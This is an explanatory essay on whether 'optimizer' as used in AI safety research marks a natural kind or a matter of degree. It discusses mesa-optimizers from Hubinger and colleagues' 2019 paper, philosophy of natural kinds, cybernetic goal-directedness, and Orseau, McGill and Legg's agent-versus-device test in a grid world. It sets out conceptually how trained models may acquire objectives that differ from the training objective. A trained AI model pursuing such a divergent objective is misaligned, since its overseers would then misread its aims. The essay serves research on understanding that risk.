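# Is an optimizer a distinct kind of system or a matter of degree?

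## The definition of an optimizer and the disputed cases

In AI safety research, an optimizer is a system that works through a set of options and picks those that score well by some criterion. A standard example is a chess program that tries out lines of play and keeps the most promising one. The term matters because modern AI systems come from a training process, so engineers do not choose their inner workings and mostly cannot read them. A trained system might search through options each time it acts, or it might follow fixed rules that happen to work. Some well-known arguments about the dangers of advanced AI concern systems that search, so they rely on a distinction between those systems and all others. Researchers disagree about whether that distinction marks a real division, a region of a continuum, or only a choice of description.

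A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and run gradient descent. This procedure computes the loss on some examples, finds which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves each one a little in that direction, and repeats. For example, a network might have a single parameter w and output w times its input, with one training example whose input is 1 and desired output is 2. If the loss is the squared error and w starts at 1, the loss is (1 − 2)² = 1 and its slope is −2. Moving w in the opposite direction to the slope, by a tenth of the slope's size, raises w to 1.2 and lowers the loss to 0.64. After a few dozen such steps, w is very close to 2.

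The finished model multiplies its input by two. Training adjusted its only parameter, w, step by step to improve a score, but the model itself just applies w without comparing alternatives. A network with billions of parameters could contain a procedure that generates several plans on each run, predicts their results and outputs the best. Training would keep such a procedure if it lowered the loss, but it would also keep a set of fixed rules that worked as well. In tic-tac-toe, simple rules already give perfect play, so search could not improve it.

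Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named the two levels. The training process is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select models is the base objective. A trained model that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"). Its objective, the mesa-objective, was not written down by any programmer and may differ from the base objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

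### The definition, clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

Whether a system does internal search depends on which algorithm it runs. If one system compares candidates before it answers and another does not, only the first counts as an optimizer by this criterion, even if both give the same output for every input.

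The space of options may consist of outputs, plans, strategies or policies (rules that map what a system observes to what it does). Read loosely, this clause covers almost anything. An image classifier scores each possible label and returns the one with the highest score, which sounds like selection among options. The paper nonetheless says that classifiers do not, in general, perform optimization. The natural defence is that the scores are the classifier's answer and no further objective inside it evaluates the labels, but this defence depends entirely on the remaining clause.

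The hardest part of the definition to pin down is what counts as representing an objective explicitly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan described a program to Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. Its variable "my_utility" holds a function that favours long paths through a maze, but its variable "my_maximizer" holds a procedure that, through bad programming, minimizes that function. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its objective is the negative of the function labelled "utility", and that a researcher who could read the names but not the code would badly misunderstand it. So the objective is whatever quantity the search actually ranks candidates by, regardless of how the code labels it.

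Read that way, the clause adds little, since anything that ranks candidates ranks them by something. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski (2021) considers a stronger reading, in which a system stores its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to decide what to do. Such a system could calculate the best action directly, without search, so the stronger reading can work as a rival definition of an optimizer.

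Hubinger and colleagues wrote that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They assumed that search provides enough structure to produce coherent objectives, but granted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

### Why the definition looks inside

Under an older and simpler approach based only on effects, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Filan raised two counterexamples.

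One disputed case, which Demski suggested, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap the water would spill or evaporate, so by the effects test the cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle. But the cap is a rigid piece of material, and a person did the optimizing when choosing its shape. Defenders of the effects test can add a simplicity condition that excludes the cap, because "rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than "optimizer of water retention" does.

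That reply fails for Filan's other example, his liver, because a liver is complicated and hard to describe mechanically. If it failed, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything it could do that would raise his bank balance much further. The liver therefore qualifies as an optimizer of his bank balance under the effects test. It is more accurate to say that a liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins, and that evolution, which selected for bodies that survive, explains the link with income. One suggested fix was to treat a large effect as a sign of an optimizer earlier in the causal history. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then seem to have come from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

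He concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs, partly because people want to know whether a program is an optimizer before they run it, and a test based on its effects can only be applied afterward. Years later he still knew of no definition that met this requirement. Other writers focused on behaviour and asked how reliably a system reaches the same outcome from different starting points, a test that an ordinary bottle cap fails.

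Hubinger and colleagues adopted the bottle cap example and defined an optimizer by its internal workings. They used a separate term, the behavioural objective, for whatever a system appears to pursue, and noted that even a brick trivially has one, because it perfectly achieves the aim of behaving like a brick.

On AXRP, Hubinger gave a further reason, which concerns prediction. Suppose a model learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to reach the exit or to reach the arrow, and it would perform the same in training either way. The difference shows only in a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Which of the two it learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias acts on a model's internal structure, for instance on how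 simple it is, so one cannot ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer without saying what an optimizer looks like inside.

Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and that nobody could read the internals of networks. Hubinger accepted both points but held to his conclusion. His maze example justifies an interest in internals, but it gives less support for focusing on search in particular. A model with arrow-following habits and one with exit-finding habits would also behave differently in the new maze, and neither would need to compare plans.

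Filan also asked about a lookup table that reproduces every action of a dangerous optimizer. The definition excludes such a table, though it would presumably be just as dangerous. Hubinger answered that training would be very unlikely to find one, because the table would have to store the results of search for situations that never came up in training. The definition picks out a structure that he expected training to favour, so its value depends on whether that expectation is right. He did not claim that it covers every model worth worrying about.

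### Clear and disputed cases

| System | Standing | Source of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A* path search | Optimizer | None |
| Lookup table | Not an optimizer | None |
| Thermostat | Disputed | Search: it has a target but compares no options |
| Go policy network without tree search | Disputed | Search: a single pass may or may not compare moves |
| Human | Disputed | Search is intermittent; nobody can write down the objective |
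| Language model | Disputed | Search within one pass or across many; the objective comes from the prompt |
| Gradient descent | Disputed | Explicit objective: the user supplies it |

A* is a textbook method for finding the shortest route on a map. It keeps a list of partial routes and scores each by adding the distance so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. If one partial route has covered 4 miles with an estimated 5 to go, and another has covered 3 with an estimated 8 to go, A* extends the first, which scores 9, before the second, which scores 11. It continues until the best route on the list reaches the destination. The search, the options and the objective are all explicit in the code. A lookup table, which only retrieves a stored answer for each input, is not an optimizer, even if someone filled it in by running A* on every map.

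A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its target temperature. It does this without comparing the predicted results of "on" and "off", so it fails the search clause, although Hubinger called it "a little bit of an edge case" when Filan asked whether it has an objective in the behavioural sense. Demski disputes whether excluding thermostats serves any purpose. He groups thermostat-like strategies with searching ones under the name "mesa-controller", because he considers two systems equally worrying if they steer equally well towards a bad outcome.

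AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores many continuations of the game and favours moves that lead to good positions. The combination clearly meets every clause of the definition. (Whether it is a *mesa*-optimizer is a separate dispute, since programmers wrote the search and training did not discover it.) The harder case is the network without the tree search, choosing a move after a single pass through its layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training programme's winter 2022 cohort, cites an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, of 3,055 for the network alone. That is very strong play, but the essay concedes that the layers may either simulate moves and compare them or hold rules of thumb that approximate the results of a search. The rating cannot settle which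 explanation is right, because it measures playing strength and the disputed clause concerns the algorithm.

Beren Millidge (2022) names the two sides of this contrast in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*. A direct optimizer works out a new solution for each situation. An amortised optimizer applies a mapping from situations to solutions that it has already learned, so most of the computation happened earlier. The two differ most when computing power is unlimited, because a direct optimizer then finds the best solution, while an amortised one only matches the pattern of solutions in its data more exactly. A tree-search chess program needs the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas an amortised player needs millions of games to learn from. Training makes the Go network amortised, but this doesn't settle the dispute, since the best way to implement a learned mapping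 might be to run a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge thought this would be difficult in networks with a fixed number of layers and no loops.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gave humans as an example of mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. On the AXRP podcast, Filan pointed out that he jumps at loud noises and spends much of the day on autopilot. Hubinger replied that people clearly do search at times, and that they use search to revise the habits they otherwise follow, but he called humans "relatively non-central" examples and declined to say what the human objective is. It is also unclear whether the definition applies to moments or to persons. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* imagines a chess grandmaster with one second to move. Years of deliberate analysis shaped her choice, but she compares little or nothing in that second, and the essay concludes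 that she is not optimizing at that moment. She could still count as an optimizer if the definition applies to persons, but then a system can qualify while it is not searching at all.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each. Within a pass, a component called attention weighs the earlier tokens against each other and draws more on some than others. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* grants that this might technically satisfy the search clause but calls that reading unhelpful. But across passes, the model reads back what it has written, so it can write out several plans, criticize them and choose one. Whether the model searches therefore depends partly on whether "the system" means one pass or the whole process of writing an answer.

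### Does gradient descent meet the definition?

Hubinger and colleagues list learning algorithms among their clear examples of optimizers. But the update rule in the one-parameter example only moves the parameter against the slope of the loss. The rule does not specify squared error and would descend a different loss if given one, so it is unclear where the objective is explicitly represented, as their definition requires.

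Some readers conclude that the definition cannot require a fixed objective, because gradient descent counts as an optimizer even though it optimizes whatever function the user gives it. By the same reasoning, GPT-4, which will optimize many things on request, counts whenever a prompt asks it to optimize something. Others reply that the 2019 paper concerns gradient descent together with one particular loss. In symbols, GD(f, o) takes a model f and an objective o, while a training run is GD_o(f), with o held constant. The term "the base objective" makes sense only for the run. On this view, GPT-4 can optimize in some contexts but has no standing objective, so it is not a mesa-optimizer.

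The same clause raised the opposite problem when researchers reported gradient descent inside a trained model. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on simple regression tasks, where the model sees example pairs and must predict the next output. The paper proved that one simplified attention layer can perform the equivalent of one gradient step on squared error. The trained models behaved much like gradient descent, and in some cases their learned weights matched the construction. The paper concluded that such transformers become mesa-optimizers. A forum summary, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, records the disagreement that followed. The commentator davidad called the result strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real. Another, nostalgebraist, replied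 that these layers have squared error built into their arithmetic and could not switch to a different loss. He argued that if an optimizer need not be able to change its objective, then every program is an optimizer, because every program maximizes the function that is highest when it does exactly what it does.

One side requires an objective that stays fixed, and nostalgebraist requires one that could change. An ordinary training run meets both requirements, since it uses a single loss throughout and that loss is a separate part of the code that an engineer could replace. The bare algorithm has no loss until someone supplies one, and the attention layer has a loss that nobody can detach. The training run is therefore a safe example of an optimizer, and whether the other two count depends on how much one takes "explicitly represented" to require. Results from the small transformers also settle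 little about large language models. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a sceptical reply to the wider claim, asks how GPT would work out a loss from a prompt in ordinary language, and which prompts would trigger the process.

### Fuzzy edge, continuum or bad definition

Useful categories usually have borderline cases. If nearly all trained systems resembled either A* or the lookup table, the thermostat and the Go network would be rare borderline cases, and the definition could be kept.

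Demski sees a continuum from brute-force search to the lookup table. The steps between them are, in order, search guided by rules of thumb, methods such as binary search that exploit a problem's structure but still iterate, direct calculation without iteration, and decision trees. He sees no good place to divide the series and proposes leaving it undivided. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* likewise predicts that optimization will increase gradually from one generation of language models to the next, without a point at which it switches on. Neither argument is decisive. A series of possible designs does not show how often training produces each of them, and skill can grow gradually even if there is a sharp difference between systems that search and systems that don't. A*, for example, searches whether its budget is ten routes or ten million.

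The definition may also combine properties that can occur separately. A thermostat has a target but does not search, and gradient descent is a search procedure whose objective someone else must supply. Whether the disputed cases show a fuzzy edge, a continuum or a bad definition depends on whether search, an explicit objective and persistent pursuit of an outcome tend to occur together in the systems that training produces.

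## What would show that optimizers are a natural kind

In philosophy of science, a natural kind is a category whose members share properties for a common reason, so that learning about some members supports inference about the rest. Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, contrasts gold, a standard example, with dirt. All gold melts at about 1,064 °C and has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre under standard conditions, so a chemist who identifies a lump as gold can predict both facts without measuring them. Someone who learns that a stain is dirt can predict very little, because substances as different as sand, oil and soot all count as dirt when people want to remove them.

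If optimizers are a natural kind, like gold, a researcher who finds search inside one model can expect it to share many other traits with other models that search. If they are a loose category, like dirt, the researcher has learned little more than that the model searches.

### Categories that support prediction

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave an early version of this idea in *A System of Logic* (1843). As Khalidi recounts in *Naturalizing Kinds*, Mill separated natural from artificial classifications by how many properties the members of each group share. He thought the members of a real kind share an inexhaustible number of properties. He objected to Linnaeus's system of sorting plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, because plants with the same count seldom have much else in common.

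That standard is probably too high, and it is hard to say what would meet it. Khalidi requires only that the shared properties matter to some science and that they not follow logically from the definition. An optimizer by definition ranks options by a criterion, so the second requirement excludes this property as evidence that optimizers are a natural kind. It would be a discovery if systems that rank options also pursued one consistent aim in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues assumed something close to this when they wrote that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective.

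W. V. Quine (1969) started from a puzzle about evidence. Call something "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. Quine's explanation was that two green emeralds resemble each other in a way that a green one and a blue one do not. The same problem arises for AI systems. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 of its models that search and finds that it can redirect each one by changing a single component. This result fits the claim that all searching models can be redirected this way and the claim that all models from this laboratory can be. The first claim deserves more confidence only if searching models resemble each other in some way that bears on redirection.

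Quine thought that similarity in general could not be defined by counting the sets two things share, since any two things share any number of arbitrary sets. He expected each mature science to replace the vague notion with its own measure, as chemists compare molecules and biologists compare ancestry or genes. Researchers could likewise drop the word "optimizer" once they have better measures of what systems do.

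### What holds a kind together

The philosopher Richard Boyd used the term "homeostatic property cluster" for a kind whose properties occur together even if no single property belongs to every member. They occur together either because some of the properties make others more likely or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. Boyd (1991) argued that such categories deserve the name "natural kind" because successful predictions depend on matching categories to causes.

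Boyd's main example was biological species. Members of a species resemble each other because they interbreed, descend from common ancestors and face similar environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) illustrates the mechanism with human height. A mutation or a fault in the pituitary gland can make a person extremely tall, but the accompanying disorders often cause early death, so such people have fewer children and extreme height stays rare. The mechanism keeps most members close to the typical pattern, but no single trait is required for membership, so an unusually tall person is still human.

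Khalidi accepts the emphasis on causes but thinks Boyd's account is too narrow. Gold is as good an example of a kind as any, but it has no homeostasis, because nothing corrects it when it departs from its typical properties. Even species change over time without returning to a normal state. Khalidi instead distinguishes core properties from the derivative properties they cause. Gold's core properties are its atomic number, 79, and a narrow range of mass numbers that give a stable nucleus. In large collections of such atoms, under suitable conditions, these core properties cause gold's colour, density and melting point.

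On this model, the core that makes optimizers a kind might be search combined with an objective stored separately from the system's knowledge. A route planner that runs A* has both. If someone closes a road, the planner finds another route to the same destination, and if someone enters a new destination, it uses the same map to find a route there. The core thus makes the planner both robust and retargetable. A lookup table filled in by running A* on the original map is neither, since its stored routes still lead down the closed road. However, a thermostat copes with a cold night and accepts a new target temperature without comparing any options. If many trained systems were like it, search would not be the core, although feedback towards a target might be.

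### Kinds and spectrums

Some philosophers require more of a natural kind than Boyd and Khalidi do. Brian Ellis holds that one natural kind cannot shade smoothly into another, because people would then have to choose where to draw the line. The chemical elements meet this requirement, since a chlorine nucleus has 17 protons, an argon nucleus has 18, and no atom can have a number in between.

Species do not meet this requirement, since one population can diverge from another over many generations without any first member of the new species. The broader category of fish has vague boundaries too. Khalidi notes that most of the roughly 30,000 species of fish live in water, breathe with gills, are cold-blooded, lay eggs and have scales. But mudskippers spend time on land, lungfish breathe air, bluefin tuna are warm-blooded and most catfish lack scales. Marine biologists still make useful predictions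 about fish. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell compared such cases to two forests on neighbouring hills, which remain two forests even if a few trees grow on the plain between them.

A smooth change in one quantity can also produce an abrupt change in others. Heating water at sea level from 20 °C to 99 °C expands it by about 4 percent. At 100 °C it boils, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much space as the liquid. Temperature varies continuously, but liquid water and steam are different states with a sharp transition between them. Window glass, by contrast, softens gradually over hundreds of degrees. Water's sharp transition also depends on pressure. Above about 218 times normal atmospheric pressure, heating takes water from a liquid-like to a gas-like state without boiling.

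Abram Demski's series of designs, from brute-force search to the lookup table, could likewise contain a point at which some important property changes suddenly, or its intermediate designs could be rare, like Whewell's scattered trees. But a measurable property doesn't necessarily correspond to a kind. Khalidi points out that objects with a mass of exactly 1 kilogram all accelerate at 1 metre per second squared under a force of 1 newton, but have few other properties in common as a result of their mass. Optimization might also be a real, measurable quantity that isn't divided into kinds.

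### Four hypotheses

There are at least four things that optimizers could turn out to be:

- **A sharp kind.** Optimizers share a core that every other system lacks, as gold atoms share their atomic number.
- **A cluster with vague edges.** Certain properties tend to occur together because something links them, but some members lack one or two of them and some systems are borderline, as with fish.
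- **A continuum without clusters.** Systems optimize to different degrees, and the degrees are spread out with no natural place to divide them, as with mass.
- **A category relative to the observer.** Whether a system counts depends on the interests or the choice of description of whoever is classifying it, as with dirt.

If optimizers are a natural kind rather than a matter of degree, tests that rely on different evidence, such as behaviour after a disturbance and computation inside the network, should agree on which systems are optimizers. Measured systems should also fall into separate groups, and the label "optimizer" should support predictions that don't already follow from its definition.

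| Hypothesis | Do independent tests agree? | Are there separate groups? | Does the label support new predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp kind | Yes, apart from errors in the tests | Yes, with nothing between them | Yes, with few exceptions |
| Cluster with vague edges | Usually, but not on borderline systems | Yes, with some systems between them | Yes, with more exceptions |
| Continuum without clusters | They may rank systems alike, but share no natural cut-off | No | A system's score does; a yes-or-no label adds nothing |
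| Relative to the observer | Only if the testers make the same choices | Only under some descriptions | Only for the purpose behind the choice |

Suppose researchers score 100 trained systems from 0 to 10 on two tests, one for recovery from disturbance and one for retargetability. If optimizers are a sharp kind, perhaps 40 systems score about 9 on both tests and the other 60 score about 1 on both. If optimizers are a cluster, most systems still fall into two groups, but a dozen lie between them and a few score high on one test and low on the other. If optimization is a matter of degree, the scores are spread from 0 to 10 with no gap. Even then, the two tests could rank the systems in the same order, so agreement between tests is not enough to establish a kind.

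The label is also more useful if the scores cluster than if they form a continuum. If they form a continuum and someone sets the cut-off at 6, systems scoring 5.9 and 6.1 get different labels although they behave almost identically, while systems scoring 6.1 and 9.8 get the same label. The label then adds no information for anyone who knows the scores. If the scores cluster, learning that a system belongs to the high-scoring group supports predictions about properties that nobody has yet measured.

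Observer-relativity is harder to show with one set of scores. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements with different reasonable choices, such as which goals to consider or whether "the system" means one pass through a network or a whole conversation. If the groups disappear or change members each time, and no set of choices predicts better than the others, the category probably reflects the observer. Disagreement between observers is weaker evidence, because one of them could have made a mistake. The philosopher John Dupré takes a moderate position between this hypothesis and the others. He holds that several classifications of the same things can be equally legitimate and still track real differences, and that a person's interests decide which to use.

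These predictions are easy to test badly. If researchers measure only A* programs and lookup tables, they will find two separate groups because they left out all other systems. Two tests that assume the same goal may agree because of that assumption. A label can also seem to predict a property that is already part of its definition. Khalidi gives the example of a fisheries glossary that defines "fish" as any harvested aquatic animal, including molluscs and crustaceans. All fish in this sense are fit for harvest by definition.

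"Optimizer" might also cover more than one kind. People long thought jade was a single mineral, but the name covers two. If the tests sorted apparent optimizers into two distinct groups, say those that search and those that only correct errors through feedback, it would make sense to split the category. A real kind can also have a poor definition. Biologists first defined vertebrates by the spinal column but now group them by descent, and the group includes some animals without vertebrae. The 2019 definition could therefore be wrong in its details even if optimizers are a natural kind.

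### The earlier debate about goals in biology

Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar category, goal-directed systems. Much of the modern debate goes back to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would aim anti-aircraft guns by predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says this work led to an essay that the two men wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

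*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes studying any object through its outputs and their relation to its inputs, leaving its internal structure aside. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. It treats purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback as the most important class. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, detects the difference between its heading and the direction of a ship, turns to reduce the difference, and repeats this as the ship moves. A cat chasing a mouse also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse will be.

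An old objection to teleology, the explanation of events by their goals, was that it seemed to let a future event cause an earlier one. The torpedo's collision, for example, would cause its earlier turn. Feedback avoids this problem because the present error in the torpedo's heading causes each turn. This account doesn't require a system to compare options, as the 2019 definition of an optimizer does, so it covers many more systems.

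The definition is also hard to apply to behaviour that fails. A cat may wait for an hour outside an empty mousehole. Its behaviour seems directed at catching a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach a relation with. One can say that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out, or that it has an internal representation of a mouse. The first answer makes the definition depend on what would happen in other circumstances, and the second abandons the decision to ignore internal structure.

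The philosopher Ernest Nagel took the first route. On his account, a goal-directed system tends to reach the same state from different starting points and by different paths, and it compensates when something pushes it off course. For example, the body keeps the amount of water in the blood roughly constant. The kidneys remove water when there is too much, and other tissues release water into the blood when there is too little.

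A pendulum also returns to the same resting point from many starting positions, although hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, excluded such cases by also requiring that the variables involved be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of another. A pendulum does not meet this condition because its displacement determines the restoring force. In the body, the water content of the blood and the activity of the kidneys can vary separately, as they do when the kidneys fail. For a less familiar system, however, the verdict can depend on which variables the analyst chooses to describe it with, so a test designed to detect a sharp kind may still depend on the observer.

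In later work, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when it is justified to treat an organism as an agent. Biologists often treat an evolved organism as if it were pursuing survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies for doing so, according to the University of Bristol's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a summary of his 2018 book. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha argues that this works only where there is "unity of purpose", meaning that the organism's traits serve a single overall goal, usually its fitness. Organisms generally meet this condition, but genes and groups meet it less readily.

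Organisms are not always unified. Some genes spread by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm even though they make the animal less fertile. A biologist who treated the whole animal as an agent seeking offspring could not explain why it has such genes. Trained models may lack unity in a similar way. A model might run a search in each of several tasks but rank the options by different, unrelated criteria in each. It would then contain search without being a single agent with one objective.

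In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether attributing goals to organisms states an objective fact, expresses a human bias or serves as a valuable heuristic. The third option sounds observer-relative, and it resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat something as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Okasha's condition makes this option harder to separate from the first, because if the heuristic works for organisms with unified traits and fails for others, its success depends on something about the organism, even if the observer is free to choose the description.

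The debate established that scientific explanations can refer to goals without assuming that causes act backward in time, and that machines can show the same patterns of correction as animals. It did not produce agreement on which conditions are necessary, or on whether the systems that meet them form a kind. Biologists also use "agent" in several senses. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, lists goal-directedness, behavioural flexibility and adaptedness among the notions that Okasha surveys. These can occur separately. For example, a flower's colour may be well adapted to attracting bees without being flexible. Much of the debate relied on single examples, such as the torpedo, the cat and the pendulum. One example can refute a definition, but finding out which properties usually occur together takes several tests on many systems.

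## Testing whether behaviour fits an agent or a device better

One way to test a system is to describe it twice, once as pursuing a goal and once as responding to its inputs, and see which description predicts its behaviour better. This doesn't require looking inside the system, but someone has to choose the two descriptions, so the test bears directly on whether what counts as an optimizer depends on the observer.

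The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three strategies for predicting how things behave, which he calls stances (*True Believers*, 1981). From the physical stance, we predict a system from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

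The intentional stance works well for a chess computer, because only a handful of the legal moves make sense for a player who wants to win. Dennett argues that it adds no predictive power for a lectern. One can suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew it would not move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

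In Dennett's view, agency does not depend on the observer's ignorance. He argues that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts is an objective fact. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people's behaviour particle by particle and would never need the stance. Dennett replies that they could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 General Motors shares, but would fail to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

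Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that such a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has found that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many errors and the other complicated with few, and both may make money by betting on the next dot. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. But people can't make money by betting on some supposed patterns, such as those astrologers see.

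### From two stances to one probability

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. They describe a device directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Any system can have both descriptions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the system's inputs and outputs over time.
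2. Choose a set of device models and give each a prior weight. Each model assigns a probability to the recorded outputs, and the weighted average of these probabilities is M_d.
3. Choose a set of possible goals and give each a prior weight. For each goal, work out the best actions in every situation, allow for some errors, and calculate the probability of the recorded outputs. The weighted average is M_g.
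4. Give the two mixtures equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule, which yields P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this in a small grid world, where an object moves one cell at a time among walls and four coloured balloons. The device models react only to the object's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rule tables. Each agent model has one goal, to reach a particular balloon. It uses the whole map to find the shortest route and makes errors at an unknown rate.

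For example, suppose the object takes nine steps to the right along a corridor towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. The device mixture starts with all four moves equally likely, so it gives the first step a probability of 1/4. Each step raises the probability of the next, to 2/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, and the product of all nine is 1/220. For an agent that wants the red balloon, every error rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, so the first correct step has a probability of 1/2. The second has a probability of 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on, and the product of all nine is 1/10. This goal has a prior weight of 1/4, and the other goals contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/40. P(agent) is therefore (1/40) / (1/220 + 1/40), or about 85 percent.

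A ball rolling down the corridor would make the same nine moves and get the same 85 percent. The agent description fits better because a balloon happens to lie ahead and because the device mixture initially gives no extra weight to objects that keep moving.

### Results in the grid world

Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities with the sign reversed. A lower score means a better fit, and each extra unit means the observed path is about 2.7 times less probable under that description. The odds below follow from the difference between the two scores.

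| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Detour to a balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Random movement, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |
| Change of target, agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | About 1 trillion to 1 for device |
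| Change of target, agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for agent |

A few simple rules explain the circling, while no balloon gives an agent a reason to circle. A goal describes the straight path better than rules do, though rules describe it fairly easily too. The difference of 6.85 units gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1.

Neither description fits the random path well. A model that gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. That model corresponds to the full list of dots in Dennett's picture, so by his criterion neither mixture describes a real pattern. P(device) is still 92 percent because the formula allows only two explanations and the device mixture fits slightly less badly.

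The same comparison gives a different result for the detour, in which the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 91.5, and both mixtures do better. By Dennett's criterion, the path therefore contains both a real device pattern and a real agent pattern, although the agent description is much better.

### When the object changes its target

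In another experiment, the object heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An agent model with a single goal must treat much of this path as errors. The device mixture scores lower than the agent mixture (64.49 versus 92.14), so the object counts as a device.

Cognitive scientists had already suggested that people often switch goals partway through a journey. Orseau and colleagues therefore also built a mixture in which an agent drops its current goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), which is 1 in 10 at step 9 and 1 in 100 at step 99. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches raises the score by at most ln 100, or 4.6 units, over 99 steps. A switch at step 30 among four goals adds about 4.8 units, much less than treating dozens of steps as errors would add. With switching allowed, the agent mixture scores 30.30 and the same object counts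 as an agent.

The object's path was identical in both calculations, but the odds went from a trillion to one in favour of a device to 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent because the modellers changed their assumption about goals.

This doesn't make the choice of assumption arbitrary, because observers who started with different assumptions could all check that the switching agents predict the path far better than the devices or the single-goal agents do. An observer who insisted on a single goal would predict the object's path less well.

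However, the experiment gave the new freedom only to the agents. It included no devices that could replace their rule table partway through, and none that could see more than the cell ahead, although the agents already had the whole map. A richer set of devices might have scored better than 30.30, and the posterior probability compares only the models included in the experiment.

The paper counts a system that changes goals as an agent only if the changes are rare. If switching goals carried no penalty, a new goal at every step could explain almost any path, and the agent category would exclude very little.

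Mistaken beliefs raise a similar problem. The general framework lets an agent have a wrong or incomplete model of its surroundings, so it could explain why a cat waits outside an empty mousehole. But the grid-world experiments gave every agent the correct map, so an object that walked efficiently to where a balloon used to be would have looked like a poor agent.

### What the probability means

P(agent) is the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. It doesn't measure how strongly the system pursues a goal, just as a 90 percent chance of rain doesn't mean heavy rain. The object that took a detour was less efficient than the one that went straight to its balloon, but its odds of being an agent were about 100 times higher. Its longer path supplied more evidence. Orseau and colleagues also note that its balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. Separate,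 graded measures of goal-directedness address the question of degree.

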